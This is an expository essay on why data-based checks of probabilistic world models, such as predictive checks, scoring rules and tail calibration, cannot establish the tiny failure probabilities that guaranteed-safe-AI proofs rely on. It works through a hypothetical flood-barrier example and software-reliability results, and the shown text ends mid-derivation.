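# Why checking a world model against data says little about rare catastrophes and conditions never observed

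## World models, the checks applied to them, and what a safety proof takes from them

A world model is a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect the world, which engineers use to predict outcomes. Examples include an epidemic simulator and the model of tides, rain and gates that a flood-barrier controller uses. Scientists and engineers have long used world models, and some AI safety researchers now hope to use them to prove that a system will almost never cause harm. Such a proof has to start from premises about the world, which the world model supplies.

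People usually decide whether to trust a probabilistic model by comparing its predictions with data. This tests the model only under the conditions in which the data were collected, and only on the events that occurred during that time. A safety proof often depends on rarer events, such as a flood that comes once in a hundred thousand operations, or on conditions nobody has recorded, including those the new system itself creates. Two models can agree on everything in the record and still differ ten-thousand-fold on the probability of a catastrophe. Passing the check then gives almost no reason to prefer one model to the other, and the probability used in the proof comes from the modeler's assumptions.

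### The vocabulary, from one opinion poll

Most of the terms are Bayesian, and one small example covers nearly all of them. In the lecture slides *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, Staton asks how likely a candidate is to win after a quick poll of 100 people splits 51 to 49.

His model assumes that every value of the candidate's true vote share between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the poll, and that each respondent backs the candidate with a probability equal to that share. This is a generative model, meaning a joint probability distribution over the unknowns and the data, so one can use it to simulate imaginary polls as well as to analyse the real one. Staton writes it in a few lines as a probabilistic program, which is computer code in which some instructions are random draws.

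The prior is the distribution over the unknowns before seeing any data, here the flat one over vote shares. The posterior is the distribution after seeing the data, p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) p(y | θ), where θ is the unknown parameters and y is the data. Staton estimates the posterior by running the program millions of times and throwing out every run whose simulated poll differs from the real one. The candidate has a majority in 58% of the remaining runs, so the chance of winning is 0.58, higher than the 0.51 many people would guess.

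The posterior predictive distribution is the forecast for new data, averaged over the posterior. For a second poll of 100 people, it centres on 51 votes with a standard deviation of about 7. Random sampling alone would give about 5, and the extra spread comes from not knowing the true share.

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Suppose the pollster had actually called fifty couples, and couples mostly vote alike. Staton's program would not produce answers in matching pairs at any vote share near one half. It would still compute a posterior, but a narrower one than fifty households can justify. Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025), in *Statistical Workflow*, treat misspecification as normal, since statisticians know in advance that nearly all their models are wrong.

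They also show how much the prior can matter when data are scarce. An experiment tested four doses of a toxin on 20 rats. Under a prior that made every slope of the dose-response curve equally plausible, the estimated slope was 10.5. A mild prior favouring moderate, positive slopes lowered the estimate to 6.4.

### Fitting, checking and revising

Bayesian statisticians seldom fit one model and stop. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, describe a loop in which the analyst builds a model, computes the posterior, checks the result, revises the model and goes round again, keeping the earlier attempts for comparison. (The loop has since grown into a book by Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2026).)

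Analysts rely heavily on two checks. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst simulates many datasets from the fitted model and looks at whether the real dataset resembles them. This uses the same data to fit and check the model, which can make the model look better than it is. Cross-validation reduces that problem because the analyst fits the model to some of the observations and scores its predictions of the rest.

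Gelman and colleagues illustrate the loop with golf putting. Their first data gave the proportion of putts that professionals holed from distances of up to about 20 feet, and a simple geometric model fitted them well. In the model, the ball goes in if the golfer's angular error is below a threshold that shrinks with distance. The only unknown is the spread of those errors, estimated at 1.53 degrees. Some years later they obtained a larger dataset, with putts of up to 75 feet, and beyond 20 feet the professionals holed fewer than the model predicted. The model had left out how hard the golfer hits the ball, which has to be hard enough to reach the hole but not so hard that the ball hops over it.

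The revised model added a parameter for control of distance and a small error term, which was needed because the enormous counts for the very shortest putts were dominating the fit. It predicted the success rate to within half a percentage point at most distances, and its estimate for the spread of angles fell to 1.02 degrees. Part of that drop may reflect the newer data. But it looks as though the old estimate also included some of the error in distance that the first model had left out, which affected predictions little up to 20 feet but made them much worse for longer putts.

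An artificial example from the same paper is clearer because the true curve is known. The data are 1,000 simulated observations between x = 0 and x = 10, scattered around the curve e^(−0.1x) + 0.8e^(−0.2x). A different curve, 1.8e^(−0.135x), almost coincides with it over this range, and the observations cannot distinguish the two. Beyond that range, the curves diverge: the true curve is about three times as high as the other at x = 50 and about eighteen times as high at x = 100.

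The same difficulty arises in public health. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (Gabry, Simpson and colleagues, 2017) estimates fine-particle air pollution across the world by calibrating satellite readings against 2,980 ground monitors, which are sparse in Africa, central Asia and Russia. It compares three models, and one of its posterior predictive checks tests whether simulated data are as skewed as the real measurements. The simplest model, a single straight line, fails this check, and a model that groups countries by their measured pollution does best. The check can therefore expose a bad model, but it only uses data from places that have monitors. Countries without monitors had to go into a region of their own, where the estimates depend on the satellite readings and on the assumption that those countries resemble the others. Cross-validation has the same limit, because the observations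 it holds out also come from monitors.

According to the course notes *Posterior predictive checks*, a model that passes "is not ruled out by the data", though it may still be a bad model. That is good enough for many purposes. If a forecaster's errors do little harm and the next case resembles the last thousand, repeatedly checking and revising the model will find most of the faults that matter. A safety proof requires more of its world model than passing these checks.

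### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of safety-critical AI should have to offer more than good test results. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They accept that testing can support a quantitative claim. A million miles of self-driving without a test driver stepping in is evidence of a low failure rate, provided the car keeps driving in the same operating domain. The evidence may no longer apply if other motorists get used to self-driving cars and drive more aggressively around them.

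Their alternative has three components. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often a ceiling on the probability of harm. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The verifier checks how well the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. It may produce a strict proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing time grows.

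A safety proof needs a world model because people care about outcomes, such as whether the city stays dry. Without one, a verifier can establish only facts about inputs and outputs, for instance that a controller never sends a gate a command outside the motor's limits. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also require the world model to cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible.

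This last requirement is the difficult one, because the guarantee holds only with respect to the world model. If the model is wrong, the conclusion can be false even when the verifier works perfectly. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work along these lines through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, whose proof certificates have the same form. Each is an argument, quick to check, that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* sets out plans for an open-source toolkit with which fleets of AI agents would produce formally verified work at great speed. Proofs may well become much easier to produce, but that would not make a conclusion drawn from a wrong premise more reliable. ARIA has also moved the programme's applied work from physical systems towards cybersecurity, where much of the environment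 is itself code and the gap between model and world is probably smaller than it is for a river.

The size of that gap depends on where the world model came from. Dalrymple and colleagues rank six levels of world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column below sorts them by the reasons for believing them.

| Level | World model | Grounds for trusting it |
|---|---|---|
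| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the AI system | Fit to data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Fit to data |
| 2 | A machine-learned generative model of probabilistic causal models | Fit to data, plus a test of whether it gives enough credence to models that people have proposed |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited | Audit |
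| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Logic alone |

The boundaries between levels are less sharp than they look in a table. The test at level 2 uses outside knowledge, but only where a scientist has already written down the relevant model. Auditors at level 3 can reject a model for leaving out a failure they know about, even if the model fits the record perfectly, but they cannot do this for failures they have never thought of. Even a level 4 model, which is based on physics, needs observations to fix its starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues observe, for example, that whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law. Level 5 avoids these problems but covers only properties that hold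 whatever the world is like.

A single system can use rigorous models for some things, such as its own sensors, and weaker ones for others, such as the people around it. The weaker models are hard to avoid. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists probabilistic causal models and sound abstractions of physical laws as research directions, and calls them challenging to construct. For systems that deal with an economy or an ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that people will often be unable to write an accurate enough model by hand, so it will have to be built with machine learning. They warn that many learning methods are prone to confident error in novel situations, and they want the model to represent its own uncertainty so that the proof can account for it.

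### The barrier example

In a hypothetical example, a controller operates the gates of a flood barrier. In each operating cycle, it reads the gauges, sets the gates and lets the water pass. Engineers have fitted a world model to a record of 10,000 independent cycles. The specification requires the probability of a flood in each cycle to be below one in a million (10⁻⁶).

The fitted model, model A, gives a flood probability of 10⁻⁹ per cycle. The verifier proves that the controller meets the specification relative to A, with a flood probability a thousand times below the permitted limit. The process that governs the barrier, model B, gives 10⁻⁵. B otherwise agrees with A, so in cycles without a flood, the water levels, gate movements and delays follow the same distributions. Although the proof is correct, the barrier floods ten times as often as the specification permits.

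The record was unlikely to reveal the danger, because under B the expected number of floods in 10,000 cycles is 0.1, and about nine such records in ten contain none. A and B make the same predictions about everything in a flood-free record, so B would pass any check that A passes. The figure of 10⁻⁹ must therefore have come from something other than observed floods. Perhaps the engineers assumed that surge heights follow a bell curve, whose tail falls away very fast. That assumption may have fitted the ordinary surges very well.

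### Tail events and unobserved regimes

What the engineers ought to do about this depends on why floods are commoner than model A implies.

The flood may be a tail event, an outcome possible under the conditions that produced the data but so rare that the data hold few cases or none. Suppose it takes a storm surge on top of a river already running high. The weather of the recorded years could have produced that coincidence but happened not to. More data would eventually distinguish the two models, because over ten million cycles B predicts about a hundred floods and A predicts a hundredth of one. The only obstacle is collecting enough data, since ten million cycles take some fourteen thousand years if each cycle is one high tide.

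An unobserved regime is a set of conditions under which the world behaves differently and for which there are no data. Suppose that human operators ran the barrier throughout the record and always closed the gates early. The new controller closes them late, to keep the channel open for shipping, and a gate that closes late against a strong current can jam. Ten million more cycles under the human operators would contain no late closures, and so no information about jamming. The engineers need a different kind of data, or knowledge of how the gates work. Similarly, another thousand air-pollution monitors in western Europe would reveal little about pollution in countries that have no monitors. Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath write of a regression line that extrapolating beyond the range of the data requires further assumptions.

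Dalrymple and colleagues think AI systems will normally face conditions that have never been observed. Powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume from the start that conditions will shift away from those in the data.

A flood-free record looks the same in both cases, so the engineers cannot use it to tell which one they are in. The two cases can also overlap. In the time it takes to collect ten million cycles, the sea level will change, the channel will silt up and somebody will replace the gates, so most of the record will describe a barrier that no longer exists.

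## What predictive checks and forecast scores detect in the tail

The engineers in the barrier example use model A, which gives a flood probability of 10⁻⁹ per cycle. The true probability is 10⁻⁵, as given by model B. The engineers have 10,000 cycles of data and two standard checks to run on them.

### Both checks on the barrier example

For a posterior predictive check, the analyst picks a test statistic T, which is any number computed from a dataset, such as its average or its largest value. The posterior predictive p-value is the probability that a dataset simulated from the fitted model has a T at least as large as the real one:

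p_T = Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y) = ∬ I{T(y_rep) ≥ T(y)} p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dy_rep dθ

Here y is the real dataset, y_rep is a simulated one, θ is the model's parameters, and I is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. In practice the analyst draws θ from the posterior, simulates a dataset, repeats this a thousand times, and calculates the fraction of repeats in which the condition holds. A result close to 0 or 1 means the real data look unusual under the model.

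The usual score for cross-validation is the leave-one-out log score,

LOO = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ),

where y₋ᵢ is the dataset without its i-th observation. The analyst adds up the log of the probability (or density) that the model gave to each observation after learning from all the others. Higher is better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A lead of one nat means that a model gave the data about 2.7 times as much probability as its rival did.

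Suppose the engineers' record contains no flood, as is true of nine records in ten, and they take T to be the highest water level. Model A describes flood-free cycles correctly, so the recorded maximum looks like a typical maximum simulated from A, and the check passes as often as it would for a perfect model.

The log score slightly favours the wrong model, A. In each flood-free cycle, A gave the absence of a flood a probability of 1 − 10⁻⁹ and B gave it 1 − 10⁻⁵, so A gains about 10⁻⁵ nats. Leaving a cycle out doesn't change this, because both flood probabilities come from fixed assumptions. Over 10,000 cycles, A's lead grows to 0.1 nats, which would move an engineer who started with even odds on the two models to about 52.5% confidence in A. Analysts often attach a standard error to such a lead, computed from how much the score difference varies between observations. Here the difference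 doesn't vary, so the standard error is zero and A's tiny lead looks certain.

The other 10% of records contain at least one flood, usually exactly one. B assigned that flood ten thousand times as much probability as A did, which improves B's score relative to A's by 9.2 nats and leaves A about 9 nats behind overall. A also fails the check on the maximum, because only about one in 100,000 records simulated from A contains a flood. Both methods therefore detect A's error clearly, but only after the kind of event they are meant to warn about has happened.

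Averaged over all possible records, B scores about 0.8 nats better than A. It must score better on average because the log score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a probabilistic forecast gets the best expected score when it is the true distribution. But the engineers have only one record, and there is a nine in ten chance that A scores better on it.

### A large error that the checks missed

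Checks can also miss errors that affect most of the data. In *Posterior predictive checks for gravitational-wave populations* (2026), astronomers fitted a deliberately bad model to simulated data to test whether the checks used in their field would expose it. The data represented 70 mergers of black-hole pairs, as observed by the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA detectors. The tilt of each black hole's spin relative to the orbit gives clues to how the pair formed. Astronomers describe this tilt by its cosine, which is 1 when spin and orbit line up and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

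In the simulated population, the cosines clustered at both ends of the range, and about 85% of events had one above 0.5 or below −0.5. The fitted model, a single bell curve, put only about 50% of events there. The astronomers rescaled the p-value so that 1 means close agreement and anything under about 0.05 counts as a failure. With realistic noise from the detectors' third observing run, the model passed the standard check on every statistic they tried, with rescaled p-values above 0.8.

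The standard check compares the tilts the model predicts with the tilts of the observed black holes. Nobody can observe a tilt directly, so the analyst draws it from each event's posterior, which uses the fitted population model as its prior. A noisy signal contains little information about tilt, so the posterior is almost identical to the prior and the check mostly compares the model with itself.

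The astronomers also tried a version that avoids the prior by using the tilt that best explains each event's signal. It did better at a moderate noise level, where its p-value for the share of events beyond 0.5 was below 0.001, compared with 0.144 for the standard check. Under realistic noise it failed too, because the best-fitting tilts were so scattered that only about half lay beyond 0.5, and very different populations would have produced nearly the same scatter. Two more elaborate variants, one of which split the data between fitting and checking, did no better.

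The information was therefore missing from the data, and changing the check could not recover it. When the astronomers applied the checks to the newest real catalogue, which came from more sensitive detectors, the checks did reveal faults in the published model, which predicted too few fast-spinning black holes.

Passing these checks also calls for caution because the same data are used to fit the model and test it. For a correct model, the p-values therefore tend to cluster around the middle of their range, so false alarms are usually rarer than the nominal 5% and real faults are harder to detect. In *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026) describe an extreme case from a related family of checks, used on neural networks that infer a simulator's parameters from its output. A network that ignores its input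 and always returns the prior would pass any calibration test that averages over simulated observations. They conclude that passing almost any diagnostic that is practical to run is necessary but not sufficient for accurate inference.

### Tail properties that no score can elicit

With enough cycles, a flood would eventually settle the matter between A and B. Some properties of a tail are more elusive. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, studied a class of them that they call max-functionals. A functional is a number computed from a probability distribution, such as its mean. It is a max-functional, M, if mixing two distributions always gives the larger of their two values:

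M(λF₁ + (1 − λ)F₀) = max(M(F₀), M(F₁)) for every λ strictly between 0 and 1.

The highest possible surge is an example. If surges can reach 5 metres in ordinary weather and 8 metres in a certain kind of storm, the highest possible surge is 8 metres, whether such storms make up half the weather or a billionth of it. Another example, at least among heavy-tailed distributions, is the extreme value index, which measures how slowly a tail falls away. Statisticians use it to extrapolate beyond the largest observation.

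A functional is elicitable if there is a score for which the true value, and no other, has the best expected result. The mean is elicitable because it minimises the expected squared error. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that no max-functional is elicitable unless it is constant. To see why, suppose some penalty did work for the highest possible surge, which is 5 metres in ordinary weather and 8 metres in storms. The report "5 metres" would have a lower expected penalty than "8 metres" in ordinary weather and a higher one in storms. In a mixed climate, each report's expected penalty is a weighted average of the two cases. The gap between the reports therefore changes linearly as the share of storms rises from 0 to 1, and at some share in between it is zero. The reports tie there, although the right answer is 8 metres and a working penalty would have to favour it.

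Some other functionals are not elicitable on their own but can be computed from quantities that are. The variance, for example, can be computed from the mean and the mean of the squares. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, a typical max-functional cannot be computed from any finite list of well-behaved elicitable quantities.

The difficulty remains if the forecaster instead reports a whole distribution, which is then graded with a proper scoring rule. Let G be the true distribution, F a distribution with a heavier tail, and F_λ = λF + (1 − λ)G their mixture. Let S(P, Q) be the expected score of forecast P when outcomes come from Q. As is usual in this literature, the score is a penalty, so lower is better.

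If F_λ were the truth, then forecasting F_λ would cost no more than forecasting G, because the score is proper. Outcomes from F_λ come from F a fraction λ of the time and from G otherwise, so this comparison splits into

λS(F_λ, F) + (1 − λ)S(F_λ, G) ≤ λS(G, F) + (1 − λ)S(G, G).

Propriety also means that S(F_λ, F) is at least S(F, F). Substituting that and rearranging gives

0 ≤ S(F_λ, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ / (1 − λ)] × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

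The last bracket is a fixed number, so a small enough λ brings the mixture's expected penalty as close as we like to that of the truth. But for any λ above zero, the mixture still has F's heavy tail, because far enough out F's contribution is much larger than G's.

Under the log score, the mixture scores at most −log(1 − λ) nats worse than G per observation, which is about λ. Suppose G is a bell curve, λ is one in a million, and F puts a probability of one in a thousand beyond ten standard deviations. The mixture then gives such an outcome a probability of about 10⁻⁹, against roughly 10⁻²³ for the bell curve. Over 10,000 observations, the expected scores differ by at most 0.01 nats. Model B is a mixture of this kind. It combines A with a world in which every cycle floods, and gives that world a weight of about 10⁻⁵.

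Earlier work had found the problem in one popular score. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that, under some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule has it, so switching to another proper score does not fix it. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that using several scoring rules together does not help either. In machine learning, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, recommend proper scores for training and comparing neural networks that forecast from tables of data, but caution that forecasts with similar expected scores can still have different tails.

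### What the theorem leaves open

Brehmer and Strokorb proved that however small a gap in expected score we choose, some forecast with a badly wrong tail scores within that gap of the truth. But if the wrong forecast is fixed in advance, its gap is fixed too. Under a strictly proper score, for which only the truth achieves the best expected value, that gap is above zero and enough data will reveal it.

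The probability of exceeding a given threshold is also elicitable, since it is the mean of a variable that equals 1 when the outcome exceeds the threshold and 0 when it doesn't. When B is true, A's expected loss is about 0.00008 nats per cycle. Over 10,000 cycles that adds up to about 0.8 nats, too little to distinguish A from B reliably, but over a million it comes to about 80 nats. The barrier engineers are therefore limited by a shortage of data rather than by the theorem.

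Brehmer and Strokorb point out that high quantiles and averages over the tail are easier to handle than max-functionals. Banks use one such average, expected shortfall, which is the average loss in, for example, the worst 1% of cases. No score elicits expected shortfall alone, but some scores elicit it together with the quantile where the worst 1% begins. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to a wide family of measures that depend only on the tail beyond a fixed quantile.

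A safety specification that caps the probability of a flood therefore limits a quantity that a score can test in principle. The theorem matters more when there are no data near the flood level and the engineers have to extrapolate from lower water levels. They would then rely on a quantity such as the extreme value index, and a good score does not guarantee that they have the right value for it.

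### The forecaster's dilemma

Ordinary outcomes dominate the usual scores, so one might grade forecasts only on extreme events, as people often do. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning, though higher courts later acquitted the scientists.

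*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives these examples and shows what is wrong with the practice. In its simulation, each outcome comes from a bell curve whose centre changes from case to case. The perfect forecaster knows the centre. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes. The extremist knows the centre but always adds 2.5 to it, a gross exaggeration when outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The table gives each forecaster's average penalty, so lower is better.

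| Forecaster | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, largest 5% of outcomes only | Censored likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist scores terribly across all outcomes but ranks first on the largest 5%. Selecting the extreme outcomes affects the ranking in the same way as multiplying the score by a weight w(y) that is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, and a proper score weighted this way is no longer proper. If g is the true density, the forecast with the best expected weighted score has a density proportional to w(y)g(y), so it treats an extreme outcome as certain. By this standard, investigators who compared models only after a flood would prefer one that had predicted a flood in every cycle.

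Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives an everyday example in which a shop reviews its demand forecasts on the days when strawberries sell out by noon. Even a calibrated forecast looks too low on those days, and a forecaster who knows about the reviews has a reason to exaggerate. Selecting cases by the forecast rather than the outcome avoids the bias. The inquiry could look at every cycle for which a model gave a high flood probability, whether or not a flood followed.

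### Weighted scores

There are also proper scores that concentrate on the tail. The last column of the table uses one of them, the censored likelihood score:

CSL(F, y) = −w(y) log f(y) − (1 − w(y)) log(1 − ∫ w(z)f(z) dz),

where f is the forecast's density. With a weight of 1 above a threshold and 0 below, an outcome above the threshold is graded on the density that the forecast gave it. For an outcome below the threshold, all that counts is the probability the forecast gave to staying below. The second term is what stops the extremist from winning, because a false alarm now costs something. Another option is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score,

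twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z)(F(z) − I{y ≤ z})² dz,

in which F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than z. It measures how far the forecast's cumulative curve is from the actual outcome, but only over the range that matters.

Weighted scores let an analyst ignore errors outside the region of interest, but they extract no more information from the data than unweighted scores do, and can extract less. If one of two candidate models is true, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the most powerful test between them at a given false-alarm rate compares their likelihoods on all the data. This is equivalent to comparing their unweighted log scores. Lerch and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted tests on a normal distribution and a heavier-tailed alternative, using samples just large enough to put about five observations in the tail region. When that region was far out, tests based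 on the unweighted log score had much more power than tests based on weighted scores.

Weighting the score toward the tail does not change the comparison in the barrier example. If the threshold is at the flood level and both models describe flood depth in the same way, the censored likelihood score gives A the same lead as the unweighted score in a flood-free record, 0.1 nats, and the same loss after a single flood, about 9 nats.

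Weights are more useful when every candidate model is wrong, as is usually the case. Different proper scores then lead to different fitted parameters, and a modeller can choose the compromise that suits the purpose. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) did this for British wind speeds in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, and got more reliable forecasts of strong winds but somewhat worse forecasts of ordinary ones.

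### Tail calibration

A score ranks forecasts against each other, so a bad forecast can still come first if the others are worse. A calibration test can fail a forecast without comparing it to others. The usual test finds each outcome's position in the forecast distribution, F(y), which is 0.9 if the forecast gave a 90% chance of a lower outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1.

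Allen and colleagues prove that forecasts can pass this test and still be miscalibrated in the tail. A forecaster who errs upwards half the time and downwards the other half may find that the errors cancel over the whole range of outcomes but not above a high threshold. Allen and colleagues therefore define tail calibration, which has two parts. In the version that Wessel and colleagues use, with a fixed threshold t, they are:

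- **Occurrence:** P(Y > t) = E[1 − F(t)]. Outcomes above the threshold are as frequent as the forecasts imply.
- **Severity:** among outcomes above t, the quantity (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)) spreads evenly between 0 and 1. Once an outcome passes the threshold, it goes as far beyond as the forecasts imply.

Both parts are needed, because a forecast can give the tail exactly the right shape and still get its total probability wrong by a factor of a thousand. Conversely, Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster who is right on average about how often outcomes exceed any threshold but badly underestimates how far they exceed it.

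To check occurrence, the analyst divides the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. A ratio well above 1 means the model underestimates how often outcomes exceed t. The ratio is more informative than a score because it shows whether the model puts too much or too little probability in the tail. It can also reveal faults that an overall calibration test averages out.

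The check needs outcomes above the threshold. If t is at the flood level and the record contains no floods, the ratio is zero for both A and B, and there are no flood severities to examine. The engineers could lower t to a water level that one cycle in a hundred exceeds, which would give them about a hundred cases. A would then pass on both counts, because A and B agree about high water below the flood level. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold is a compromise between reaching the real tail and keeping enough data.

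### Choosing a severe test

The statisticians who developed the Bayesian workflow would object that a check on a convenient statistic was never meant to certify a model for every use. They say there is no general recipe for choosing checks, and recommend looking for "severe tests", a term they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. The model would probably fail such a test if it were going to give misleading answers to the questions that matter most.

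The black-hole example supports this advice. A bell curve can match the average and spread of almost any population, so checking either one there would reveal almost nothing. Checking the share of events with a cosine beyond 0.5 was much more useful, and with cleaner measurements it immediately showed that the model fit poorly.

The barrier's engineers need to know whether the flood probability is below one in a million. Counting floods is the obvious severe test, since a single flood would be almost conclusive evidence against A, but severity depends on the data as well as the statistic. Suppose the engineers accept a false-alarm rate of 5%. A and B make identical predictions in the 90.5% of records without a flood, so any check will reject A in only about 5% of those records. Even a check that rejects A in every record with a flood would have an overall chance of catching the error of 0.905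 × 5% + 9.5%, or about 14%, and no other statistic can do better with these 10,000 cycles.

The engineers could have found this out before relying on the check by simulating a few thousand records from B, running the check on each and counting the failures. The same workflow encourages analysts to simulate data under assumptions that differ from the model's. The check catches a tenfold breach of the specification only one time in seven, so a pass should give little reassurance.

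Checks may detect more at a real barrier than in this example, where B was built to agree with A about everything except floods. If the model's fault is that real surges have a heavier tail than its bell curve, the fault will probably also affect the hundred highest surges on record, and a check aimed at those could be fairly severe. The engineers would still have to assume that whatever produces high water also produces floods. If the danger comes from closing the gates late, which never happens in the record, any check with a 5% false-alarm rate has only a 5% chance of detecting it.

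## How much failure-free data a low failure rate requires

The best possible check on the barrier's 10,000 cycles detects model A's error about one time in seven. A general inequality shows that no statistic could do much better and gives a minimum for the number of cycles the engineers would need.

### A limit on every test

A test is a rule for deciding, from a record y, whether to reject model A. Let φ(y) be the probability that the rule rejects A on seeing y, which for most tests is either 0 or 1, and let p_A(y) and p_B(y) be the probabilities that the two models give to that record. The false-alarm rate is the chance of rejecting A when A is true. The power is the chance of rejecting A when B is true. Subtracting one from the other gives

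power − false-alarm rate = Σ φ(y) [p_B(y) − p_A(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible records. Records that are likelier under B add to the sum, and records that are likelier under A reduce it. The sum is therefore largest for a test that rejects A on every record likelier under B and on no others. Statisticians call this largest value the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no record is possible under both. No test's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than this distance.

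In the barrier example, the records that are more likely under B than under A are exactly those that contain a flood. Their total probability is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000, or about 0.095, under B and 0.00001 under A, so the distance is about 0.095. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore detect the error at most 14.5% of the time. This limit is slightly above the 14% that the best possible test achieves.

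A longer record increases the distance, but the distance for n cycles is at most n times the distance for one cycle, which here is about 10⁻⁵. To detect the error 95% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, the engineers need a distance of at least 0.9, which takes at least 230,000 cycles.

### The rule of three

The simplest test is to wait for a flood. If the flood probability is p per cycle, the chance of n cycles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. Under B, the engineers would need about 300,000 cycles, or about 425 years at one cycle per high tide, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flood.

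The same equation gives the rule of three, which says that after n failure-free cycles, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is 3/n. Ten thousand failure-free cycles give a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴, three hundred times what the specification allows. Showing that the probability is below 10⁻⁶ requires three million failure-free cycles, and supporting model A's figure of 10⁻⁹ would require three billion.

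The 95% means that if the true probability were above 3/n, a failure-free record of this length would occur less than 5% of the time. The chance that the barrier is safe also depends on how plausible that was before the data were collected, so it is not necessarily 95%.

A barrier that barely meets the specification will probably fail this test. With a true flood probability of 10⁻⁶, it has a 5% chance of getting through three million cycles without a flood. If the probability is 10⁻⁷, the chance rises to 74%. If one flood occurs, the engineers need about 4.7 million cycles in total, with no second flood, to reach the same conclusion.

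### Software that must almost never fail

Software engineers faced this problem when computers took over critical functions in aircraft. The usual requirement for civil airliners was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, which is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a critical system that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

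In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. A computer that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, over a million years, before its first failure. Ten thousand such computers running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

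They also examined two ways of avoiding such long tests. The first is a reliability growth model, which predicts a program's future failure rate from how the rate has fallen as programmers found and fixed bugs. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to under 0.001 over the first six fixes. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running time.

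The second is redundancy. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

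Butler and Finelli show how easily a test could miss this. If each version fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour, independence implies about 10⁻¹⁰ coincident failures per hour. If the real rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred years of testing would probably still reveal no coincident failure, since the expected number is only about 0.09. The barrier engineers are in almost the same position with their 10,000 cycles. Someone might arrive at 10⁻⁹ for the barrier by multiplying the failure probabilities of three safeguards, each one in a thousand, but a flood-free record would hardly test whether a single storm can disable all three.

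Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. The barrier's controller is also a slow system, and at a tenth of a second per cycle, a simulator could run it through three million cycles in under four days. But the simulator would take its tides and surges from the world model, so the test would check the controller, not the flood probability in model A.

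### What a clean run predicts

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem as Bayesians. They assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ, and start with a vague prior in which every value of λ is equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the posterior density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance that the next t hours are also free of failures is then

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

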